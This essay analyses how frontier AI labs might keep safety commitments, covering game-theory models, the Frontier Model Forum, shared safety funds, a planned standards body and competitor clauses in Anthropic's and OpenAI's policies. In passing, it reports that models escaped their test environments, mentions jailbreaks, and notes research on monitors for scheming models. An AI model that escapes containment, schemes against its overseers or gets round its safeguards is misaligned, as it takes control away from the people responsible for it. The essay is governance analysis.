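All these contracts leave open what to do about a lab that openly declines to sign. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, treat such a lab differently from one that signs and cheats. In their model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. Taking precautions costs money and time, so an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast in the main runs, but if it wins it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Before a race, the two can commit to safety, and the commitment holds only if both agree. The model follows a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. They can use five strategies:

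| Strategy | Commits to safety? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Safe signer (AS-in) | Yes | Safe if the other developer commits, unsafe otherwise; never punishes |
| Safe non-signer (AS-out) | No | Always safe |
| Cheat (AU-in) | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Honest refuser (AU-out) | No | Always unsafe |
| Punishing signer (PS) | Yes | Like a safe signer, but punishes a partner who cheats |

Punishment slows the cheat and, to some extent, the punisher. In a second version, an outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations, slows the cheats, and the model no longer includes signers who punish.

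If the chance of disaster is below 33 percent, the developers as a group do better by taking the risk. Above 78 percent, safe behaviour spreads without help. Between 33 and 78 percent, the developers would be better off if all of them were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads.

Han and colleagues first let developers punish all unsafe behaviour, whether or not anyone had promised to be safe. When punishment slowed the target a lot and the punisher only a little, it suppressed risk-taking even in much of the range where risk-taking benefited the group. When it slowed both equally, unsafe behaviour remained common in much of the middle range.

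Voluntary commitments reduced both problems. At low risk, the honest refusers took over and nobody punished them. Punishing signers took over in the lower part of the middle range, and safe non-signers took over at higher risk. Institutional punishment had similar effects, although halving the penalty weakened the improvement in the middle range. Cheats could survive when punishment was inefficient, so the commitments still needed an effective sanction.

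Honest refusal doesn't spread in the middle range because signers develop safely only when their rival has also signed, so a refuser faces unsafe competition and gains nothing by refusing. The signers' conditional safety is a withdrawal threat aimed at one rival. Frontier labs could hardly copy it, since a lab can't develop the same model carefully against five rivals that signed and recklessly against a sixth that refused. Han and colleagues expect larger groups to behave similarly but leave commitments among more than two developers to future work.

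The 33 percent line also depends on the model's assumption that a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk, so a one-in-three chance of disaster can count as worth taking. If the harm also reached rivals and the public, honest refusal would be much more harmful than it appears in the model.

### Pledging the prize

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, firms promise to donate a large share of any extraordinary profits from AI to good causes. This makes winning less valuable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the promise to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. In that model, how much safety a firm gives up for speed depends on its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0.5, a firm considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster.

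The pledge reduces how much a firm gains by winning rather than losing, because part of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins. If the firms pledge the whole prize, they have nothing left to race for, so they choose full safety.

Whether firms sign the clause depends on how much they value the donations. Suppose two firms have an enmity of 0.5 and don't yet know who is ahead. Each firm's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, on a scale where full safety takes up 1. The paper's formulas imply that without a clause, the risk of disaster is 23 percent and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58, if winning safely is worth 1. With everything pledged, a firm's payoff is the value it puts on the donations, so it signs if that value is at least 0.58. The clause is more attractive when the race is more dangerous. With six firms, the risk rises to 50 percent and the expected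 payoff falls to 0.29, so donations that a firm values half as much would be enough.

The clause works like an assurance contract. It takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so no firm risks being bound alone.

A firm might still regret signing once it learns how capable its rivals are. The paper concludes that firms would rarely want to withdraw, because a clause is often easier to agree on when everyone knows who is ahead. Firms that are behind have a reason to stay, since they share in the benefit of a prize they would otherwise lose. The paper argues that the leader would prefer a smaller pledge but would still rather keep the original clause than have none.

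Under the paper's formulas, however, the leader may quite often want to withdraw. If the firms value donations at 0.6, a full pledge gives the leader a payoff of 0.6. Without the clause, its payoff equals the level of safety it chooses, which increases with its lead and passes 0.6 when the lead is above 0.3. This happens 72 percent of the time with two firms and 38 percent with six. The leader is also the firm that would have the profits to donate.

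Renegotiation could keep some of these leaders in. If the leader is 0.4 ahead, for example, a pledge of 29 percent is enough to secure full safety, and the leader's payoff is 0.88, compared with 0.80 without a clause. Once the lead reaches 0.5, however, the leader can be fully safe and still win, so it gains nothing from any pledge.

### Who would hold the money and judge a breach

Salizzoni and colleagues need an intermediary that can see what every player did, hold the deposits, follow the refund rule and stay solvent. A bank or trust company could do everything except see what every player did. The researchers suggest that a smart contract, a program that releases funds automatically, could also serve as the intermediary. But someone would still have to establish whether a lab had secretly trained a model or cut its safety research. The researchers assume that everyone sees every default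 and leave unreliable monitoring for later work.

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, imagines a consortium of AI developers that would do this checking. Members would register their plans for each major training run in advance, share their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and submit to random audits. A member would automatically lose access to the shared weights within 72 hours of a verified breach of the rules. Young assumes that an audit catches a cheat 80 percent of the time, a figure no one has tested on frontier labs.

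Deposits must be larger when audits are imperfect. In the six-lab example, an 80 percent chance of detection raises the necessary penalty from 0.7 to 0.875. If auditors also check only half the labs in each round, it rises to 1.75. An honest lab that wrongly failed an audit would lose the same amount, which is more than it earns from two rounds of cooperation. Labs would surely insist on a right of appeal, and an appeal is hard to complete within 72 hours.

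A deposit might have to be very large to secure a slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, a firm that races while its rival keeps pacing raises its own value by about 4 percent at a hazard of 0.9 and 19 percent at a hazard of 0.6. If the deposit were the only deterrent, a lab might have to stake up to a fifth of its value, and would have to add to the deposit as its value grew. A threat to resume racing would reduce the amount needed, so labs would probably want both the threat and a deposit. Salizzoni and colleagues suggest that governments could pledge bonds as security for a treaty. A lab's nearest equivalent may be its own shares.

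Enforcement is easiest when the intermediary already holds the money. A lab that had only promised to pay a penalty could contest it in court for years, perhaps in another country, while the race continued. The Windfall Clause is the hardest of these pledges to enforce, because a firm owes payment only after it has become extraordinarily rich. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* repeats O'Keefe and colleagues' warning that such a firm might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

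Refunds, deposits and penalties work much better for contributions that are easy to verify. Anyone with access to the accounts can tell whether a lab has paid its share into a common research fund. To tell whether it has kept to an agreed pace of development, an assessor would need to see its unreleased models and know how it uses its computing power.

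## Pooled funds and shared findings at the Frontier Model Forum

Several frontier labs already pay into shared research funds and exchange safety findings, partly through the Frontier Model Forum. No company is publicly known to have left one of these schemes. But the sums are small, and the companies publish too little for outsiders to know whether any has cut back.

### Who belongs and what they owe

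Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In May 2024, the Forum's website still listed only these four members. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it had six members, the newer two being Amazon and Meta. Elon Musk's xAI was not a member.

To qualify for membership of the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. It must acknowledge their risks publicly, publish guidelines for evaluating them, support safety research, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. It must also take part in workshops and support the Forum financially for at least three years. Members' fees fund the Forum, and members' representatives sit on the board that oversees it, according to the Forum's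 *Our mission* page.

If the three-year minimum applied to the founders from the start, it ran until July 2026, a month after Meserole testified. Amazon and Meta joined later, so their three years end later. All six were still members in June 2026, but this is therefore weak evidence of how they behave when they are free to leave.

The published criteria cover admission but not expulsion. If a member's safety work lapsed, its competitors' representatives would presumably have to judge it.

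### What the members exchange

In March 2025, every member signed an agreement on sharing safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three subjects:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards)
- threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons or attack computer networks

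The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary, so a member can apparently sign and still withhold a finding. An online forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, notes that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the members will enforce it.

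The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to prepare guidance on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes. The update gives no figures for individual companies.

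Labs may also share findings privately that they would otherwise keep to themselves. The forum comment suggests that a lab's legal and communications staff would be more willing to let researchers show sensitive work to other labs than to let them publish it.

Some of the sharing protects the members' businesses. According to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a web article relaying an April 2026 Bloomberg report, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese companies. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which lets a competitor copy its abilities cheaply. All three companies have a commercial reason to help stop this, so their cooperation is weak evidence of whether they would pay for safety work that mainly benefits others.

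### What exclusion takes from a lab that leaves

The Forum's confidential findings are a club good, which the members can withhold from a lab that leaves. In the six-lab example, each lab earns 0.8 a round when all contribute. Suppose one leaves and the other five carry on:

| Type of safety work | Payoff of the lab that leaves | Payoff of each remaining lab |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | 1.5 | 0.5 |
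| Findings shared only among contributors | 0 | 0.5 |

A lab that leaves gains 0.7 a round if the work is public and loses 0.8 if the work is private. The other five each earn 0.5 in both cases, so they lose nothing by denying the lab access. Permanent exclusion deters a default at the same discount factor as grim trigger, 0.47, if the labs notice defaults at once. But after an exclusion, the labs that kept their word still share findings, whereas under grim trigger they would have nothing. The students at Brown University raised their contributions sharply when they could expel one another.

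The labs might still forgive the defaulter if it offered to contribute again, because each would gain 0.3 by readmitting it.

A member that stays but shares little is harder to deal with. It pays its fees, attends the workshops and receives everyone else's findings. If it reports few vulnerabilities, the others can't easily tell whether it found few or withheld some. They would need access to its internal tests, which they are unlikely to get under a voluntary agreement.

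Exclusion can also hurt the labs that impose it. If they withhold a warning about a jailbreak from an expelled lab, a criminal may use that lab's model in an attack, and governments may then tighten the rules for everyone. Sending an existing finding to one more lab takes almost no extra resources. If weaker safeguards at the excluded lab reduced each other lab's payoff by even 0.1 a round, each would get 0.4 by shutting it out and 0.5 by sharing with it, even if it gave nothing back.

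In its February update, the Forum said it plans to pilot voluntary exchange with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. This could make non-members' models safer, but it would also reduce what a member loses by leaving, unless they have to share findings in return.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than 10 million dollars. The fund pays for independent research, including tests of dangerous capabilities. The Meridian Institute, its first administrator, named the donors in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), but neither that notice nor the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists how much each gave. The public therefore can't tell whether the four companies paid equal shares or one of them paid most of the money.

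The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, reports grants totalling more than 5 million dollars to 11 organisations, chosen from over 100 proposals. One grantee, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The announcement still puts the fund at over 10 million dollars and names only the four founders as company donors. There is no sign that Amazon or Meta contributed, or that the founders stopped cooperating with them for not contributing.

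The founders may have had nothing to withdraw. They made their commitments in 2023, before the newer members joined, and the Forum has announced only how it will use the remaining money. The fund survived because the Forum took over its management after the administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it would close.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a larger fund called the Alignment Project. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and a coalition of public, private and philanthropic supporters. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, provided computing power.

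OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that they and four other new partners brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the £12 million increase and about a fifth of the total. The institute doesn't give separate figures for Anthropic, AWS or Microsoft. Google and Meta do not appear among the supporters.

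Anthropic and AWS therefore contributed for several months while OpenAI and Microsoft did not. None of the announcements makes one company's support conditional on another's. In Computer Weekly, OpenAI vice-president Mia Glaese justified the company's contribution by saying that independent teams need to test different assumptions. The later contributors may have followed their competitors' example, as conditional cooperators would, or the British government may have persuaded them. In either case, the early contributors did not need to make public threats.

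All nine partners that the UK AI Security Institute named from the launch of *The Alignment Project* were still on its list in August 2026. When the institute announced the first grants, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. But by August, it had written on the project's page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason for the change, and no company had announced that it was withdrawing.

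A company that stopped supporting either fund would lose little, because it could read whatever the researchers published.

### Small sums beside the race

£27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate in Transformer's report, so the two funds total roughly $46 million. That money is spread over several years, and part of it comes from governments and philanthropists. According to the web article on distillation, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together spend tens of billions of dollars competing with each other. Even if that means only $20 billion, the funds amount to about 0.2 percent of it. The comparison is rough and leaves out the labs' own safety teams, which probably cost far more than their gifts to outside researchers.

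In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn asks whether investment in safety can keep pace with the industry's growth. There seems to be room for more investment. The Alignment Project received over 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 of them, using criteria including relevance, feasibility and the quality of the team, and funded 60. Some of the 41 shortlisted applications it turned down were probably worth funding.

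Small contributions are also easy to sustain. Suppose the bad publicity from leaving a fund would cost a lab 7 million dollars. In the six-lab example, a lab saves a net 70 cents for each dollar it withholds. The bad publicity would therefore deter a lab from withdrawing a contribution of up to 10 million dollars even if no rival responded, but would do almost nothing to deter it from withdrawing a billion.

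The absence of withdrawals is poor evidence that withdrawal threats work. Members may stay because the exchange benefits them, because leaving would look bad, or because they had promised three years of support. A company could also have reduced its share without telling anyone. However, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI backed the Alignment Project even though Google and Meta did not. This is evidence against the idea that any free riding makes cooperation collapse, and labs seem willing to tolerate some of it at these prices.

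### Does sharing pay for itself?

The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September 2026 that models had escaped their test environments. A serious accident at any of these labs could bring lawsuits, lost customers and stricter rules for the others, so a lab that finds a weakness has a selfish reason to warn its competitors.

A lab can have reason to share its findings and still be tempted to leave the research to others, because finding a flaw usually costs much more than reporting it. Suppose a lab spends 1 to find a flaw and gains 0.3 by fixing its own model. Telling its five rivals costs another 0.05 in total and reduces the lab's expected losses from accidents by 0.02 per rival, or 0.1 overall. Once the lab has found the flaw, it gains by reporting it, even without any threat from the others. But finding and reporting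 the flaw costs 1.05 and returns only 0.4, so the lab wouldn't look for it.

The Forum's members could therefore share findings smoothly while doing too little research. Counting the reports they share would not reveal the shortfall, because nobody can count the flaws that a better-funded search would have found.

Disclosing an accident may expose a lab to a lawsuit, and antitrust law limits what competitors can tell one another. In a brief on information sharing and incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to "enable and incentivize responsible information sharing".

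Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, doubts that coordination is needed. Fladgate reports his view that labs already have strong natural incentives to develop at a safe pace. In the six-lab example, this means a private return above 1, at which every lab contributes unprompted. The escapes are evidence against his view, but not decisive evidence, because a lab with strong incentives to be careful can still make mistakes. Meta's membership of the Forum is consistent with his position, since a company can find shared warnings useful and still reject common rules.

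### A standards body without the government

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed going further than the Forum by creating an AI safety standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* disclosed the talks in September 2026. They began before Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on September 12 for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

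By September 24, the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had originally wanted federal involvement, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays that this stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

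The most detailed account of the new body is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language article based on The Information's report. The body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, define how labs should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or how it would divide that work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

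Accredited auditors could address the Forum's main weakness by detecting members that stay but contribute little. It is less clear whether those members would face any consequences. The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf, but Stan notes that nobody has set out the new body's enforcement powers. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels can lose its business. An AI lab that left a voluntary body could keep selling its models. Leaving would hurt the lab more if large customers or insurers required a certificate from an accredited auditor.

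李 reports that the planners don't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, although these companies could come under the standards later if their models become more capable. Without a law, the body would still need their consent. Some people in the industry also worry that the body could become a barrier to entry. A group that can exclude labs for neglecting safety can also use that power against competitors, and outsiders may find it hard to tell why a lab was excluded.

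Anthropic and OpenAI have made at least one joint commitment without Google. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, they were among ten AI companies that signed a declaration with six governments in November 2026. The signatories promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, shut down systems that go wrong, and develop and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

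The three companies had apparently not launched their standards body by early December 2026. On December 1, Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* that Anthropic and OpenAI were still publicly calling for structured constraints on the most advanced models.

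## Company safety policies that loosen when rivals do less

Frontier labs publish their own safety policies, which set out how they will test dangerous models and what safeguards they will apply. Some of these policies include a competitor clause, which allows weaker safeguards in response to what rivals do. No contract or joint body governs such a clause, so the company that wrote it decides when it applies and can rewrite it.

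A competitor clause can be a threat meant to change a rival's conduct, in which case it succeeds if the company never has to carry it out. It can also be an exit condition, which is meant to be used and frees the company from a burdensome promise whatever the rival does next. Rivals can't always tell which they are facing, because the same words can serve both purposes.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

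Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

That description mentions no exception for competition. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have read the policy as a promise to pause alone, and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. In the comments, readers disagreed about an earlier essay on such commitments. One pointed out that the essay discussed escape clauses, while another thought it would be odd if a promise to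 delay until safeguards were ready had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

The rewrite took effect on February 24, 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Of the stronger measures, it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix on competitors sets out when Anthropic will still delay a model:

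| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it matches them |
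| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

In the first situation, Anthropic's promise to delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The appendix gives no figure for a significant lead. It also does not cover the situation that worries most people, in which several labs are closely matched and at least one has weak safeguards, so Anthropic has no commitment to delay in that case.

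The company has revised the policy several times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps all three promises and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic introduced this wording in April and explains on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) that it only clarifies a freedom the company already had. Outsiders could hardly show that Anthropic had failed to consider a pause.

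### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

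*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports a second reason. Under the old policy, crossing a capability threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even stop work. This gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed one, which could have misled the public about the danger.

In its first argument, Anthropic considers what happens if its rivals carry on, and gives less attention to whether a pause might persuade them to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, a leader can sometimes slow down to find out whether its rival will follow, and lose little by doing so. Anthropic's first two promises would allow something similar. The company would wait while it was well ahead and stay careful if its competitors turned out to be careful too. If they didn't, it could resume.

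Unlike the firms in that model, Anthropic can't see its rivals' speed. Waiting also uses up the lead that the promise depends on. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. If its rivals continue at full speed, the promise can delay it for only about two months, however long the safety work takes.

### OpenAI's clause and others like it

OpenAI wrote its clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, as part of an update to its Preparedness Framework. Under this policy, OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities and decides on safeguards. The company announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

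OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when OpenAI published the framework.

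OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's when the facts are unclear. OpenAI must keep its safeguards until it confirms that things have changed, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic is therefore free to continue when it is uncertain, and it expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

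But OpenAI also judges its own compliance. Its *Preparedness Framework* lets company leadership approve or reject safeguard recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. No outsider has to agree that a rival's system is high-risk. In a 2026 announcement about legal compliance, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

In the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Google included a broader condition, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month involved a less obvious comparison with rivals. Its strictest threshold applied to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival had already released a model that made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model did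 not cross that threshold.

### How the clauses work as threats

A withdrawal threat can influence a rival only if the rival knows what would trigger the withdrawal, expects to lose something from it, and believes the company would carry it out. The table applies these tests to the two most detailed clauses.

| Test | Anthropic's promise to delay while ahead | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Could a rival recognise the trigger? | Hardly, because it depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead | Partly, because a release is public, but "high-risk" and "comparable" are matters of judgement |
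| Does the rival know what the company would withdraw? | Yes, the delay | No, OpenAI doesn't say which requirements it might change |
| Would the rival mind? | Yes, if it wanted a slower race | A little, because an accident at OpenAI could hurt the whole industry |
| Would the company gain by carrying it out? | Yes, it could resume development | Yes, it would save money and time |

Both clauses are easy to believe, because each company would benefit from using its own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's stock market prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. A company in that position would have a strong incentive to end a delay.

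Neither clause does much to punish carelessness. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead ends when a rival catches up, whether or not the rival was careful, so a follower can release Anthropic from the promise just by going faster.

Anthropic's second promise does reward careful rivals, because Anthropic will match their safeguards if all of them have strong ones. That makes it closer to a conditional offer than to a threat. But one careless competitor releases Anthropic from the promise, so the others have little influence. Suppose Anthropic has five competitors with highly capable models, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being careful enough. The chance that all five are careful is only 33 percent. Each competitor's choice matters only if the other four are careful, which has a 41 percent chance.

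OpenAI's trigger is better chosen, since it concerns the conduct that OpenAI would want to deter. The fourth condition limits the damage, because OpenAI can't become less safe than the developer that provoked it. However, a careless rival can therefore predict that OpenAI will remain the safer company and that its response will be mild. OpenAI has good reason to want that limit, but it makes the clause a weak threat, though a fairly responsible exit condition.

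Even a clear and harsh clause would achieve little if only one company had it. In the six-lab example, at least three labs have to withdraw to deter a default, so Anthropic and OpenAI could not deter one by themselves, even if both were certain to withdraw. Their policies also don't commit them to act together.

For these reasons, the clauses are mainly exit conditions. Anthropic hopes they will also influence other labs, and writes that such commitments "may help avoid an inadvertent 'race to the bottom' on safety". But that influence depends on competitors demonstrating their safeguards clearly enough for Anthropic to check.

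### A trigger that experts couldn't settle

Events in late 2026 showed how hard it is to tell whether the conditions in Anthropic's policy have been met. The policy's promises about competitors apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic intends to identify using a threshold for automated research. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

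Version 3.4 allows two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, provided that automated research plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow about 81-fold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

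METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article written partly by a bot, adds that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private report. In the public version, Anthropic gave the acceleration only as less than 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

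According to Zinner, Anthropic told American financial regulators on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what its current models had done. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but a rival would have had to guess whether Anthropic's promises now applied. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

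The declaration may also be relevant to the worry that burdensome commitments discourage honesty. Anthropic declared the threshold after it had removed the strict pledge to pause, as one would expect from GovAI's account. But this is only one case, and a company selling shares to the public has legal reasons to disclose such things.

When Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model, its promise to delay applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Such evidence seems unlikely. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's view that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about all of them, which is also hard to get. Anthropic could therefore have reached its most serious threshold without triggering either promise to delay. It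 did postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, but described this as a voluntary step.

UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report from early November that Anthropic was considering revising its rules again to preserve human control over AI development.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that policies of this kind concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how developers would respond together if prevention failed. Developers prepare too little for a joint response because each would bear the cost of its own preparation while the benefits spread across the industry. To make the policies more useful to other companies, Mengesha draws on nuclear safety and pandemic planning and proposes that developers tell each other in advance what they would do if particular things happened,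 and how they would decide.

For competitor clauses, this would mean Anthropic explaining how it measures a lead and OpenAI naming the safeguards it might relax. A rival could then predict the consequences of its own conduct, which is necessary for a threat to influence it. But a careless rival would also learn exactly how far it could go before anyone responded.

### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei has long argued that a company can improve its rivals' behaviour without threatening them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push the others to adopt it. Rivals can use safety techniques that the company publishes and may have to match its standards to attract staff.

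His main evidence comes from recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

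Attracting staff and customers through safety work is a plausible way to escape the free-rider problem, because the lab that does the work gets the benefit. If those staff and customers were worth more to a lab than it saves by defaulting, the lab would contribute without any threat. The advantage would shrink as other labs copied the practice, but a lab that then dropped it alone would start to lose recruits.

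The recruitment story is weak evidence, though, because Amodei names no practice or company, he has a stake in the conclusion, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Safety policies are a better example. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article critical of Anthropic, credits the company with having "more or less invented a genre" when it published the first Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta later published their own policies.

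Amodei also provided some evidence against his theory. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a reply in which Amodei lists safety measures that cost Anthropic business. One is a set of strict filters that stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The filters also block some legitimate biology, and Amodei says competitors sometimes advertise their more permissive models to Anthropic's customers. Another is Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, a policy he believes no other frontier company has copied.

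These examples suggest that rivals copy a lab's practices when they are cheap or attract staff, but when a practice drives customers away, rivals try to win those customers instead. Anthropic's promise to adopt a competitor's better safeguards is similarly limited to cases where the cost is comparable or lower. A pause is about the most expensive practice a lab could ask its rivals to copy.

The strategy also depends on the company's position. Amodei thinks a company can do more to raise other companies' standards if it leads, but he admits that leading also speeds up the field. In an example from the same list, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. Amodei says Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting. The example shows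 that a leader may hold back a release for safety, although Anthropic still offered the models to selected partners and kept developing them.

### Did competition defeat the pledge?

Anthropic's critics see the removal of the pause pledge as the strongest evidence against the race to the top. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the pledge was the only part of the original policy that really bound the company. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes the policy as an experiment in self-restraint that Anthropic began when it was worth about $4 billion and later abandoned. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed the change among Anthropic's decisions that he thought conflicted with its mission. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

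The critics are right that Anthropic dropped its most expensive promise, which could have required an indefinite pause. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and to publish regular risk reports, whatever its rivals do, but both commitments cost far less than such a pause.

By its own account, Anthropic withdrew the pledge before the situation it feared had arisen. Expecting trouble was enough to end the commitment, as in the experiments with a known last round. This is arguably worse for voluntary standards than breaking the pledge under the pressure of a race would have been.

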